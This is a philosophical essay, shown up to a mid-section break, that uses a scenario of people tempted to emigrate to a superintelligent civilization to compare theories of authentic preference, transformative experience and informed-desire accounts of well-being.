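Christman's 1993 version has four conditions for a desire to be a person's own. First, she did not resist the development of the desire, or would not have resisted had she been aware of it. Second, her lack of resistance was not due to anything that limits self-reflection. Third, her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception. Fourth, she is minimally rational about the desire now, with no manifest conflict of desires that significantly affects her behaviour. By 2009 he asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected critically on the processes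 that led to it. She would be alienated if she judged the desire negatively or reacted to it with a negative emotion.

These two versions can give different results for Dev. If someone had told him in the viewing room that the civilization chose this display because it would work on him, he might have walked out. On the 1993 version, that resistance counts against the desire being his own. If he thinks today about how he came to want to leave, he may be annoyed by the trick but still delighted with the desire, which is enough for the 2009 version. But the display helped to make him the man who is now reflecting, so the old problem returns in a milder form. Chloe's case depends on timing too. On the day she crossed the border, she might have resisted becoming someone who could not settle at home, but by the third week she probably would not have.

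Paul Benson objects that Christman's test of non-resistance misses influences that go too deep for anyone to resist. He describes an eighteen-year-old student who excels in her work and has many friends, yet regularly feels bad about her looks and spends a great deal of time and money on her hair and body. She has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her appearance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains, Benson doubts that she would have resisted this idea even if she had been aware of absorbing it.

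In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) uses a more drastic case. An exceptionally nice woman has worked hard to become the person she is. Overnight, without her consent, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. Mele thinks she is not responsible for her actions, however coherent her new values are. He has long explained this by saying that such a process bypasses her capacities to assess the values and accept or reject them.

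He states the condition with some care. A person is not responsible for an action if four things are true:

1. For years, his values kept him from acquiring even a desire to do such a thing.
2. He was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he is not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed them.
4. Because of the new values, either he cannot bring himself to do otherwise, or the only values that would help him do otherwise are themselves implanted and radically unlike his old ones.

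Dev almost certainly does not meet this condition, since his old values never ruled out wanting to leave. His wish might still not be his own, because the condition describes only one way of losing responsibility. Dev is more like Phil, another of Mele's characters, who believes for philosophical reasons that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight, and the next day he spends several hours building a house for charity, as he often does, and thinks he deserves some credit for it. Mele expects that few readers would deny Phil responsibility for his good deed. The surgery bypassed Phil's judgement, but he had valued this kind of work all along. If Dev had been planning to leave for years before he saw the display, his position is much like Phil's, but if the display converted him from a firm loyalty to the human society, he is closer to the woman with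 the killer's values.

Historical accounts also imply that two people with identical minds can get different verdicts. Suppose Dev has a double who happened to see the same display through a window, without anyone having chosen it for him. The two men now think exactly alike, yet one man's wish to leave may be his own while the other's is not. Frankfurt would reject this implication. Mele accepts it, and history does settle some similar questions, such as which of two indistinguishable banknotes is forged. But the difference might be only that Dev has a complaint against whoever chose the display, which does not settle whether his desire is his own. If the display is accurate throughout, I think the fact that someone chose it for Dev does not make his desire less authentic. This argument is less convincing for the nice woman, who lost a character she had built herself.

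Another objection is that nobody chose their first values. If a person owned a value only when she had accepted it in the light of values she already owned, no child could come to own any values. Mele avoids this by requiring only that a person lack a certain kind of bad history. He imagines Athena, who springs into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values. He also imagines "minutelings", cloned bodies that technicians keep unconscious for years, then merge with a copy of someone's psychology and can keep alive for at most a minute. He does not claim that Athena is possible, and he takes no position on whether a minuteling would be responsible for a decision. But if beings like these could be responsible for their first act, responsibility would not require any past as an agent. We would still need to say which histories are bad, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy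 entry on personal autonomy warns that this is very hard to do without relying on the idea of autonomy itself.

### Contents and circumstances

Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and counts her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She seems to approve of all this without reservation. Defenders of strong substantive accounts of autonomy hold that nobody can autonomously prefer servility, so the content of her preference is enough to disqualify it as her own.

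Weaker versions place no limits on what people may want but require them to have an attitude such as self-respect or trust in their own judgement. Benson describes an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a physician, treats her as mentally unstable. Because she trusts him, she stops regarding herself as competent to answer for what she does, even though her reasoning is intact. Contact with far more capable minds could have a similar effect. A resident might ask to leave because she no longer thinks any human's judgement about how to live, including her own, is worth much.

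Susan Wolf requires an ability to recognise what is right. In her example, JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, grows up to fully endorse his father's values, but his upbringing has destroyed his capacity to tell right from wrong. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, describes a deep rift between accounts based only on structure or procedure and those that, like Wolf's, also require a capacity to recognise and respond to the norms that apply to one's choices.

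On Marina Oshana's social-relational account, autonomy depends partly on conditions outside the mind. A person must have real power over the matters that are most important in her life. A medieval serf lacks that power, even if he is content and has thought his situation through. At the border, her account leads us to ask how much control people on each side have. Emigrants might depend entirely on the goodwill of the superintelligent civilization. The residents might too, if that goodwill is all that keeps their territory safe.

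The standard complaint against strong substantive accounts is that they reserve autonomy for ways of life the theorist finds acceptable. Both sides at the border could use them this way. Someone who regards life among superintelligent minds as dependence could call the wish to go there servile, and someone who thinks accepting death at eighty shows a lack of self-respect could dismiss the wish to stay. Uma Narayan describes the women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India, who veil in public and live in relative seclusion. They know this limits their education and mobility, but they value the propriety and standing it gives them. Narayan objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". Anyone who explains away a resident's choice to stay should have to answer the same objection.

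Andrea Westlund offers a test that does not depend on what the person wants. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position, but only one is willing to respond to other people's criticisms. Westlund counts that woman as autonomous even if the criticisms don't persuade her. An official at the border post could apply this test by talking to the person. Critics reply that people who have thoroughly absorbed a set of norms can often defend them fluently, and Dev might pass the test easily after watching his display.

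### What an observer would say

In his work on adaptation, Colburn had already denied that a preference is suspect just because it has a cause or formed unnoticed. Here he adds that another person's influence does not make it inauthentic either. If a friend chooses a Handel recording to lend you, hoping it will get you hooked, your new taste may still be perfectly good. He also rejects appeals to the "true self" as circular if that self consists of authentic preferences, and obscure if it is supposed to exist before them.

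His own proposal extends his account of covert influence to all preferences. A preference is inauthentic if its true explanation has to stay hidden from the person who has it. He now describes this as a gap between the person's explanation and that of a well-placed observer. In an ordinary case, I say I want to learn the piano because piano music is valuable, and the observer explains my wish in much the same way. In a bad case, a working-class student says he does not want to go to university because learning for its own sake is pointless, while his teachers can see that his parents' incomprehension and lack of ambition have shaped him.

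Suppose Dev says he wants to leave because people across the border live for centuries. He then learns that the civilization chose the display because it predicted this fact would move him. He can accept that and still want to leave for the same reason, so his desire doesn't depend on his not knowing how it was produced. But suppose the display worked because the narrator's voice resembled his dead brother's. If learning this would make him lose the desire, or keep it only as a craving he disowned, it was not authentic.

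Colburn's definition has an awkward result for the reluctant smoker, whom he mentions to show that getting what one wants is not always good for one. She knows why she craves cigarettes, so her craving has no covert explanation and seems to count as authentic. He could reply that a craving she disowns is not really a preference, but then her approval helps determine which desires count after all. He also defines authentic preferences as those whose satisfaction helps a life go well, so deciding whether a desire is Ben's own requires deciding whether satisfying it is good for him. Someone can use the test of covert explanation without accepting this second definition.

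### Changes that people do not notice

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, apply this debate to AI systems that advise people such as doctors and judges. They call accounts like Frankfurt's static because these accounts assume that the person formed her present values authentically. Philosophers disagree about which changes of value are authentic, so *Autonomy by Design* proposes only a basic condition: the person should be able to become aware that her values have shifted. Otherwise she cannot judge whether the change fits her central commitments.

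They cite experiments to argue that AI systems can change people in ways they don't notice. Vicente and Matute had people classify medical images with help from a biased AI system. After the help stopped, these participants still made more errors than a control group. Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, using an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their own view, compared with 30% when it did not.

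These findings concern errors and opinions, which may be easier to shift than core preferences. They also show only that people failed to notice, which a simple warning might have prevented. As a remedy, Buijsman and colleagues suggest "positive friction", which means designing a system to interrupt its users occasionally so that they reflect. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test how well it works. Friction should help most while someone's values are beginning to drift, because once the standards she reflects with have changed as well, reflection may only confirm the change.

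Dev satisfies their condition because he knows that he used to want to stay, but he does not know why someone showed him that particular display. To cover his case, the condition would have to require awareness of the cause of a change as well as the change itself, which would bring it close to Colburn's.

### The preferences they started with

Before contact, all five preferred to stay, and their past had shaped that preference too. Suppose Ana's school taught nothing about the border and her parents changed the subject whenever she asked about it. Frankfurt and Watson would still count her old contentment as her own, since she approved of it and thought her life was good. They would also count her new wish to leave as her own if she approves of it and judges leaving to be better, so she cannot use their accounts to decide which of the two to trust.

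Christman would ask whether she would have resisted becoming content if she had understood how it was happening. Perhaps she would have, if she had realised that adults were hiding things from her. But a thorough enough upbringing would have left her with no wish to resist, like the student in Benson's example.

Mele's condition covers the sudden reversal of values for which a person is already responsible. A small child has no such values, so the condition would not cover a government that raised every child to dread the border, but it could cover a civilization that reversed an adult's loyalties overnight. Anyone who used it as the only test at the border would therefore be stricter about new preferences than about old ones. Mele need not approve of the government, since he does not claim to have listed every way of losing responsibility. Wolf could object to the government's methods if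 they had damaged the children's ability to recognise what matters.

Some relational theorists, including Susan Brison, hold that autonomy requires an adequate range of significant options. On that view, a resident who could live only one way may gain autonomy when the border opens, even if she goes on living as before.

### Where the accounts disagree

The table assumes that Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev approve of their wish to leave, that Eve wants to be rid of her longing, and that Dev does not know why the civilization chose his display.

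| Account | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | own | own | own | own | not own |
| Dworkin | own | own | own | unclear, for want of a rule about influences | not own |
| Watson | own if she judges leaving better | own | own if her new values support it | own if his new values support it | own only if she values what she longs for |
| Christman, 1993 | own | own | depends on when she would have resisted | probably not own | probably not own |
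| Christman, 2009 | own | own | own | probably own | not own |
| Mele | not ruled out | not ruled out | not ruled out | not ruled out, unless it reversed his values | not ruled out |
| Strong substantive | depends on content | depends on content | depends on content | depends on content | depends on content |
| Weak substantive | own if she still trusts her judgement | own | own if she still trusts her judgement | own if he still trusts his judgement | doubtful if contact has shaken her self-respect |
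| Oshana | depends on her power over her life | depends on his power over his life | depends on her power over her life | depends on his power over his life | depends on her power over her life |
| Colburn | own | own | own | depends on how the display worked | own, unless a disowned longing is no preference |

Ben asked a question and believed a true answer, which is not a fault under any of the accounts. A strong substantive theorist could still object to what he wants, but the same objection would apply to Ana, Chloe and Dev, who want the same thing. The disagreement about Dev would narrow if we knew whether he would keep his wish after learning how the display worked, and whether the display appealed to values he already had. It is harder to say what further fact would settle Chloe's case, because she may judge her month across the border differently now than she would have before she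 went.

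## Choosing an experience that will change what you value

After her month across the border, Chloe wants to go back for good, but the month may have changed her values. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that decision theory offers no straightforward advice to someone considering such an experience. Much of the debate that followed bears on whether the person who returns can still judge on behalf of the person who left.

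### Durians and vampires

Paul calls an experience transformative if it transforms someone both epistemically and personally. It transforms her epistemically if it teaches her what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. It transforms her personally if it changes her core preferences, and with them who she takes herself to be.

Paul (2014), in *The Transformative Experience*, illustrates the epistemic kind of transformation with durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit that some people find repulsive and others call the king of fruits. Someone who has never eaten durian cannot know from a description how it will taste to her. She learns this when she first tastes it, but the experience does not otherwise change her.

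Becoming a vampire would change a person in both ways. In Paul's story, you have a single chance to convert. Modern vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, and they gain immortality, strength and new senses. All your friends and relatives have already converted and say it is fabulous, but when you ask for details, they reply that no human can understand what it is like. So you cannot know what you would be choosing if you accepted or missing if you refused. A resident whose neighbours have emigrated and write home urging her to follow is in a fairly similar position.

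### A value nobody can supply

The earlier calculations for Ben followed the standard rule of decision theory, which is to choose the option with the highest expected value. He valued a successful departure at 100 and a failed one at 20, so he needed only a better estimate of the odds.

Paul would ask where he got the 100. Her argument, as Villiger (2024) lays it out in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, runs roughly as follows:

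1. In personal decisions, much of an outcome's value depends on what it would be like for the person to live it.
2. She assesses this by imagining herself living it.
3. She cannot do so for a kind of experience she has never had.
4. So she cannot value the outcome, and the calculation cannot start.

Better odds would not help, because there is no value to multiply them by.

Personal transformation adds a further problem, which Paul illustrates with a woman who has no children, likes her life and thinks of herself as essentially child-free. Suppose all the research shows, and all her friends say, that people who become parents come to rate parenthood far above their old lives. If she aims to maximise utility, she should give up her present self for a future self with different values and higher utility. Paul thinks rationality would then require a kind of self-alienation.

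Her own solution is for Ana to ask whether she wants to discover what life across the border is like and who she would become, rather than whether that life would be good. If Ana values that discovery for its own sake, she can choose rationally without knowing how the life will turn out, and the choice is authentic because it rests on a desire she has now.

Few philosophers have accepted this. Bykvist (2015), reviewing Paul's book, says he does not care about such discoveries and doubts that this makes him irrational. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that choosing on the value of discovery alone is no better justified than choosing on moral value alone, since either way the person ignores most of what matters to her. The proposal also fails when both options are unfamiliar. A resident whose family and neighbours have nearly all gone would discover something new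 whether she left or stayed in the empty village.

Paul sets aside moral and other non-experiential reasons, which narrows her argument. Bykvist notes that she allows that someone can rationally refuse to become a vampire because they think vampirism is immoral. Likewise, a resident who stays because she thinks humans should govern themselves does not need to know what the other life is like. Villiger defends Paul, arguing that the unknown experience could always be good or bad enough to outweigh the reasons the person knows about. That is true of residents who would trade self-government for a good enough life, but some would not.

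### Finding out without going

Other critics, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on transformative experience, think people can know more beforehand than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling gives someone at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Sharadin points out that parenthood usually brings lost sleep and lost money, both familiar to graduate students in philosophy. Paul replies that if an earlier experience was similar enough, the person had already gone through the transformation. Bykvist reports that Paul concedes more in the afterword to her book, where she suggests that only some features of an experience affect its value and that a person may already know those features from other experiences.

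This helps more at the border with some features than with others. A resident who has recovered from a long illness knows something about good health, but nobody on the human side has lived for three centuries or kept a backup copy of herself.

Imagination might fill some of the gap. Amy Kind argues that imagining a transformative experience is harder than imagining an ordinary one but not different in kind, so a person with a good enough imagination could imagine parenthood by building on experiences such as babysitting. The evidence on how well people do this is mixed. Villiger cites a finding that people with serious conditions, including paraplegia and cancer, rate their well-being higher than healthy people expect theirs would be with such a condition. He also cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli that found people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse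 than their feelings about familiar ones, though this could mean that they forecast both badly.

The most promising reply is that a person does not need to know what a life is like in order to predict how much she will value it. Pettigrew treats the missing value as one more thing to be uncertain about. In his simplified example, 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% value it at 3 and 30% value it at −12. A prospective parent who has no reason to think he is unusual can use these figures as his own probabilities:

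0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

If he values remaining childless at 0, he should remain childless, though he still has no idea what parenthood would feel like.

Paul objects that someone who decides this way replaces their own judgment with data about other people and becomes alienated from the decision. Pettigrew answers that he consults the data as evidence about his own future values, not to let the majority decide what is right. I find this persuasive, and Paul partly agrees. According to Villiger, she accepts that a person can authentically refuse heroin on scientific evidence alone, because that evidence is so clear.

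The evidence at the border would be much weaker. Sarah Moss points out that a person can learn her own chances from a group statistic only if she can rule out belonging to an exceptional subgroup. Suppose half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural call it that. A woman who may decline one does not know that her own chance is half. Similarly, the first people to emigrate are likely to be restless, so a resident who has always been content cannot assume that their letters describe what would happen to her.

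### Where Ana and Chloe fall

Hearing about another life usually informs people without changing what they value. Ben, for example, revised a probability but kept his values. A conversation or a book can change someone's values too, as religious conversions show, but a true answer to a practical question rarely does.

Ana's case is less clear. Watching people who do not age does not teach her what it is like not to age, so she has not had the relevant epistemic transformation. But the worth she gives to staying fell from 50 to 30. If that was a change in her values, she has had a small personal transformation without learning what the other life is like, roughly the reverse of the person who tries durian. She is not transformed in Paul's strict sense, but if she goes, she will be choosing a transformative experience without knowing what it is like.

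Chloe comes closest to having had such an experience. But she spent only a month there, as a visitor with a home to return to, so she still does not know what it is like to live there for two hundred years or to outlive everyone she grew up with. Paul's epistemic objection therefore applies to her second crossing too, though less strongly than to her first. The problem of changed preferences is worse the second time, because she now weighs the two lives using values that the month may have given her.

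Changes like these can also happen gradually. Villiger describes how Carel and Kidd extend Paul's idea to include transformations that build up from experiences too small to transform anyone individually. Years of glancing across the border could change Ana in this way. Carel and Kidd also distinguish between transformations that people choose, those that simply happen to them, and those that follow from a choice made without thinking of the change. Ana's is of the second kind. Chloe's is of the third if she went across for the month only out of curiosity and never considered that she might come back different.

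### Giving a vote to the person you would become

Even if Ana can predict how her values would change, she still has to decide whether her present or her later values should count. Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. He thinks the present self should decide for the whole group by taking a weighted average of how its members value each outcome.

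We can apply this to Ana before the view across the border has unsettled her, this time rating whole lives out of ten.

| | Rating of staying | Rating of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Ana now | 8 | 3 |
| Ana after leaving | 2 | 9 |

If the later self has a weight of *w* and the present self has a weight of 1 − *w*, the average rating of leaving is 3(1 − *w*) + 9*w*, or 3 + 6*w*. The average rating of staying is 8(1 − *w*) + 2*w*, or 8 − 6*w*. Leaving has the higher average when 12*w* is greater than 5, so when *w* is above 5/12, or about 0.42. This means leaving could have the higher average even if Ana gave her present self more weight than her later self.

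But that calculation uses the 2 from the table, which is how Ana would rate staying if she had left. If she stays, she will never have the values behind that rating, so it seems the rating shouldn't count in judging that life.

Pettigrew's own rule excludes the 2 that Ana would give staying if she had left, because it counts only the ratings of selves who exist in the outcome being rated. If Ana stays and her values hold steady, every self in that life rates it 8. Leaving then wins only if 3 + 6*w* is greater than 8, so *w* has to be above 5/6, or about 0.83. With equal weights, the first method favors leaving by 6 to 5, while Pettigrew's favors staying by 8 to 6.

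He also argues against giving the later self equal weight, because under the rule people living in oppression should then often learn to love it, if that would raise their scores more than reform would. He finds this monstrous. Even in milder cases, he thinks, we suspect that people who drop their values so easily have sold out. He therefore proposes giving less weight to selves whose values differ more from the present self's. In his example, Aneri chooses between becoming a conservation officer, which suits her, and joining the police, which she would come to value more. She values life as a conservation officer at 6, both now and later. She values police work at 2 now, but would value it at 18 once she was used to it. She should join the police only if her later self gets a weight above (6 − 2)/(18 − 2), or 1/4. Ana's threshold is much higher because her later self would be only slightly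 more satisfied than her present self is at home.

The length of the life across the border complicates this. Suppose we ignored distance and gave every year of Ana's life equal weight. She is forty, and leaving scores 3 by her values in every year so far. Her later years would make up more than five-sixths of the total only if she lived across the border for more than two hundred years. An ordinary emigrant could not live that long, but one who does not age could. Anyone who thinks Ana's present commitments should still prevail over so many later years has to say, with Pettigrew, that later selves count for less as they grow less like her.

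Pettigrew concedes that the method can give different verdicts when someone describes the same outcomes in more detail. It also assumes that a 9 from one self means as much as a 9 from another, and it is hard to see how Ana could check this. Paul objects that it treats future selves as strangers with interests to balance, when the difficulty was to understand how they could be oneself. Rebecca Chan, another philosopher, might go further. She argues that the infinite happiness of a believer does not benefit the unbeliever who considers converting for its sake, if conversion would replace everything that makes up his practical identity. On that view, a life rated 9 might benefit somebody other than Ana.

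### Going by stages

Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about these choices before Paul did, doubted that any such calculation could settle them. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. In a small decision, such as choosing among identical boxes of corn flakes, a shopper has no reason to prefer one and simply picks, as an Oxford University Press (2021) blog post on her work puts it. Big decisions change a person's core beliefs and desires and are hard or impossible to reverse. Nobody can fully justify one by her present values, because the decision will change them.

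Ullmann-Margalit thought people could still act reasonably by making the change more gradual and reversible, like a couple who live together before marrying. Chloe did something similar, and a resident could go more slowly still, staying for a weekend, then a month, then a year. But if each visit makes the next look more attractive, a series of reasonable steps may lead her to a life she would have refused to choose all at once. The option to go back may also be of no use to her, because she has changed too much to want it.

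Agnes Callard thinks that gradual change in what someone values can be rational throughout. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) considers a student who sets out to appreciate classical music. The student cannot yet hear what makes the music worth the effort, so its full value cannot be her reason for starting. But she has some sense that the music has value she is failing to appreciate, and she practises to correct this. Callard calls this aspiration, and calls the student's reasons proleptic because they anticipate a value the student grasps only in part.

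Callard denies that a person makes one decision and then waits for it to transform her. In a review of Callard's 2018 book *Aspiration*, Thomason explains that people who become parents have usually spent a long time imagining parenthood, reading about it and watching other people's children. When they decide to go ahead, they are already in the middle of a longer change.

The idea of aspiration fits some emigrants better than others. A resident who suspects that the people across the border understand music or mathematics more deeply than she does, and who studies for years before asking to join them, is an aspirant, and much of the change in her is her own work. Someone who wants only to stop ageing is not an aspirant, because he already values health and a longer life. Aspiration also does not guarantee that the value is real. A person can work hard to appreciate something and then find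 little in it to appreciate, or persuade herself that there is more than there is.

### Being glad afterwards

Chloe may say that she is glad she went. If the experience itself made her approve of it, she would say this whether or not going was right, so her saying it is not evidence that it was.

Pettigrew illustrates the problem with the example of Deborah, who wants a child. She has a virus, and if she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk will have passed in three months. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and would not exchange it for the one she might have had later. She can therefore truly say, "If I do it now, I'll be glad I did," but that is a terrible reason for not waiting.

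He objects that her reasoning ignores what she values now and makes the wrong comparison. If Ana leaves, her later self will be glad because she will value leaving at 9 and staying at 2. Pettigrew's rule instead compares that 9 with the 8 she would give to staying if she stayed, and it also counts the 3 she gives to leaving now. If Ana stays, she will also be glad she did, because she will value staying at 8 and leaving at 3. Since she would approve of either choice after making it, she cannot use that approval to decide between them.

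Staying may even strengthen her preference for staying. In the discussion after Paul's talk, the psychologist Molly Crockett mentioned evidence that people come to prefer what they have chosen. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) cites research by Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift to fit the society they join. These effects would leave both those who stay and those who emigrate content, whichever life was better for them.

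A small calculation shows how much evidence remains. Suppose that half of all departures are good for the person who leaves, by some standard other than her later opinion. Of those for whom leaving was good, 95% say afterwards that they are glad. Of those for whom it was bad, 90% say the same, because the life has changed what they value. On hearing that an emigrant is glad, we should raise the chance that leaving was good for her from 50% to about 51%. If she says she regrets it, we should lower that chance to 33%. A single complaint from someone who has lived there would therefore count for much more than another enthusiastic letter. (Whether people who have lived both ways can settle which life is better is a larger question than whether they are pleased with their own choice.)

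Approving of a change afterwards does not show that the process was acceptable either. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines a man who is firmly opposed to adopting a child until his government wears him down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child, and when the government reveals its methods, he says he is happy it used them. Pettigrew still thinks the methods were incompatible with the man's autonomy. If the display worked on Dev in a similar way, his gratitude ten years later would not excuse the people who chose it.

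### Unforeseen but still one's own

None of this shows that Chloe's new values belong to someone else. If a value were a person's own only when her earlier self would have approved of it, a father who had never wanted children could not call his love for his daughter his own. Pettigrew says that he does not now endorse the preferences he would have if he adopted a child, but it would be odd to conclude that they could never become his.

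Asking only whether Chloe approves of her new values now is too lenient, as the man who adopted illustrates. It makes more sense to look at what she was able to do while she was changing. Suppose she could ask questions during her month, write home, notice that her tastes were shifting and leave early if she disliked it. She didn't foresee how she would change, but she had a part in it. Now suppose her hosts filled every hour with things they knew would make her old life look shabby, and kept her too busy to think about it. She might end up with the same values and be just as surprised by them, but they would now be in doubt because of what her hosts did, not because they surprised her.

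A person can also change partly through the act of deciding. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) distinguishes changes caused by an event that follows a choice from changes a person makes by choosing. In one of her examples, a Hollywood plastic surgeon gives up her wealth to volunteer as a doctor in a war zone, and she may already be a different person when she decides. Chang thinks a person can, within limits, create new reasons to act by committing herself. Not everyone accepts that wanting or willing something can create a reason for it. But Chang's idea fits a resident who has weighed everything she can know, finds that it doesn't settle whether to leave, and makes herself an emigrant by resolving to go.

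Ana's wish to leave can be her own in any of these ways even if she doesn't know what she will become. She has good reason to want better health and a longer life, which she already values, and she may want to find out what the rest is like. If she says she wants to go because life there feels better to the people living it, she is relying on what other people have told her.

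## Whether people who have lived both ways can settle which is better

John Stuart Mill thought the testimony of people who had lived both ways could settle which is better. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he answered critics who called hedonism a doctrine fit for swine by arguing that some pleasures are better than others in kind, and he offered a test for identifying them. If all or almost all people who have experienced two pleasures decidedly prefer one, that one is more desirable. If they would keep it even though it brought more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is higher in quality. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill applied this test to ways of life as well as to single pleasures.

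A supporter of leaving could use it like this:

1. Nearly everyone who has lived on both sides of the border prefers the other side.
2. What nearly everyone who knows both prefers is better.
3. So life on the other side is better.
4. So Ana's new want is a correction and not a corruption.

Step 4 is hasty, because a trick can make someone want something that really is good, as may have happened with Dev. Mill's wording also limits step 3. He excludes any preference that comes from a feeling of moral obligation, so if a woman comes home after ten years to nurse her father, her return is not evidence against the life she left. For the same reason, even a unanimous verdict would not settle whether a resident may leave her own father behind. But step 2 raises most of the philosophical problems.

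### An adviser who knows everything

The modern descendants of Mill's test are full-information accounts, on which what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew all her options vividly. These accounts are meant to deal with misinformed desires. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) mentions a woman desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that the marriage would be doomed. Ignorance can also hide a benefit, since someone who has never tasted pineapple may not know she would love it.

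In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick formulated the idea that a person's good is what she would desire now if she foresaw all the consequences of every course open to her and could imagine them adequately. Richard Brandt asked in 1979 which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton added a further step in 1986 by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want, given the actual self's situation. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why this step was needed. Suppose an uneducated labourer's fully informed self has learned mathematics and now longs to work on hard theorems. That longing has little to do with what is good for the labourer.

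This makes the informed self an adviser, and Shemmer doubts that we know what standard the adviser should use. If the adviser wanted leisure for himself and hard work for the labourer, we would suspect him of malice. We could require him to be benevolent, but benevolence means aiming at the other person's well-being, which is what the account was meant to explain. Shemmer also imagines an informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require. The convert wants his actual self to follow him, but the actual self has no good reason to do so. Similarly, a resident might know every fact about the other civilization and still be free to love it or not, and an adviser who had come to love it would recommend it anyway.

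David Enoch raised a more basic difficulty in 2005, in a passage quoted in Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online discussion of the problem. We check a watch's batteries because the time does not depend on the watch. If whatever the watch read were the correct time, we would have no reason to check them. Likewise, if an informed person's preference made a life good, it is unclear why she would need to be informed. The requirement makes better sense if her preference is evidence that the life is good, rather than what makes it good. On that reading, people who have lived both ways are witnesses, and we can question them as we would any other witnesses.

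### Holding two lives in mind

An ideal witness would know what each life is like for someone living it. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that relying on such a witness is unworkable. He considers two ways she might gain this knowledge. In the serial version, she lives one life after another and remembers them all. In the amnesia version, she forgets the earlier lives whenever she begins a new one.

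The serial adviser never experiences the later lives as the people who ordinarily live them would, because she remembers the earlier ones. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, illustrates this with lives that all include 1963. News of President Kennedy's assassination would shock her only the first time. The amnesia adviser avoids this problem, but someone has to restore her memories before she can compare the lives. She will then view them all from whatever outlook she has at that moment, and at another moment she might rank them differently.

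Real people are always serial judges, who live one way and then the other. When Chloe comes home, she lives there as someone who has been across the border, and she has to rely on memory for what it was like not to know what she was missing. So she can no longer experience the life that Ana would give up.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that an adviser who could fully appreciate two very different lives would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality from which to prefer one. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, choosing licorice ice cream over peach does not change one's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness does. One must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems, not that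 one is impossible.

Campbell tries to defend the comparison by requiring less of the judge. She experiences each life exactly as it feels from the inside, as often as she likes, and reports only which was more satisfying. She compares the lives in pairs, and a life gets two points for a win and one for a tie. Campbell concedes that she cannot fully appreciate a sadist's pleasure and a philanthropist's at once, but nobody can fully taste chocolate and strawberry at once either, and we still compare them. He expects different judges to agree because each would be reporting a fact about the same experiences.

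This seems a good answer to the narrower question of which life feels more satisfying. Campbell allows that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and he hopes that most of us would still not want it. Ana could learn from his judge how the two lives feel, but she would still have to decide how much that matters to her.

J. David Velleman objected in 1988 that facts move people differently depending on how they are represented. A resident could learn from a table of figures how long people live across the border, or learn it by spending an afternoon with a three-hundred-year-old woman, and the same information might leave her wanting different things. Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't help, since a film and a friendship can be vivid in different ways. Velleman also pointed out that no actual person can know everything. The resident's mind would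 have to be altered first, and in a passage Campbell quotes, Velleman says "there may be many different alterations that would do the trick". If those alterations lead to different preferences, there is no single thing she would want if fully informed.

*On the Limits of Idealized Values*, a 2021 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of her would value. Carlsmith had been inclined to think this, but he worries that the view is indeterminate, since different ways of idealizing her may produce selves who disagree, and circular, because she already needs values to decide which idealization to trust. He also thinks it can make people too passive, as if they only had to wait to be told what they care about. Suppose Ana could consult one informed self who had spent a century across the border and another who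 had spent it deepening her life at home. If they disagreed, she would have to decide which of them to become.

A commenter on Gwern's piece suggests that when informed selves disagree in this way, the two lives are incomparable. Other comparisons may still be possible. Another commenter imagines a day spent reading a good book and a day being beaten up by baboons, and easily ranks them.

Some defenders have responded by requiring less information. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) relies on the preferences people can actually form with accurate information and careful judgement, rather than those of perfectly informed agents. How much information they need may vary with the person and the choice. Sobel's and Rosati's arguments have much less force against this view, as Norlin noticed at the time, because it doesn't require anyone to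 know everything. But it again relies on fallible people's reports about lives they partly know.

### Which life came first

Campbell points out that a flavour of ice cream may be rated lower when tasted after Mint Chocolate Chip than after "Lima Bean Delight". The order in which people experience two ways of life may also affect how they rate them. The simplest such effect would be for people to rate whichever life they are living now more highly.

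Suppose people can rate lives out of 100, and everyone adds 10 points to the life she is living. The table shows what movers in each direction would say, depending on how good the two lives are for them without the bonus.

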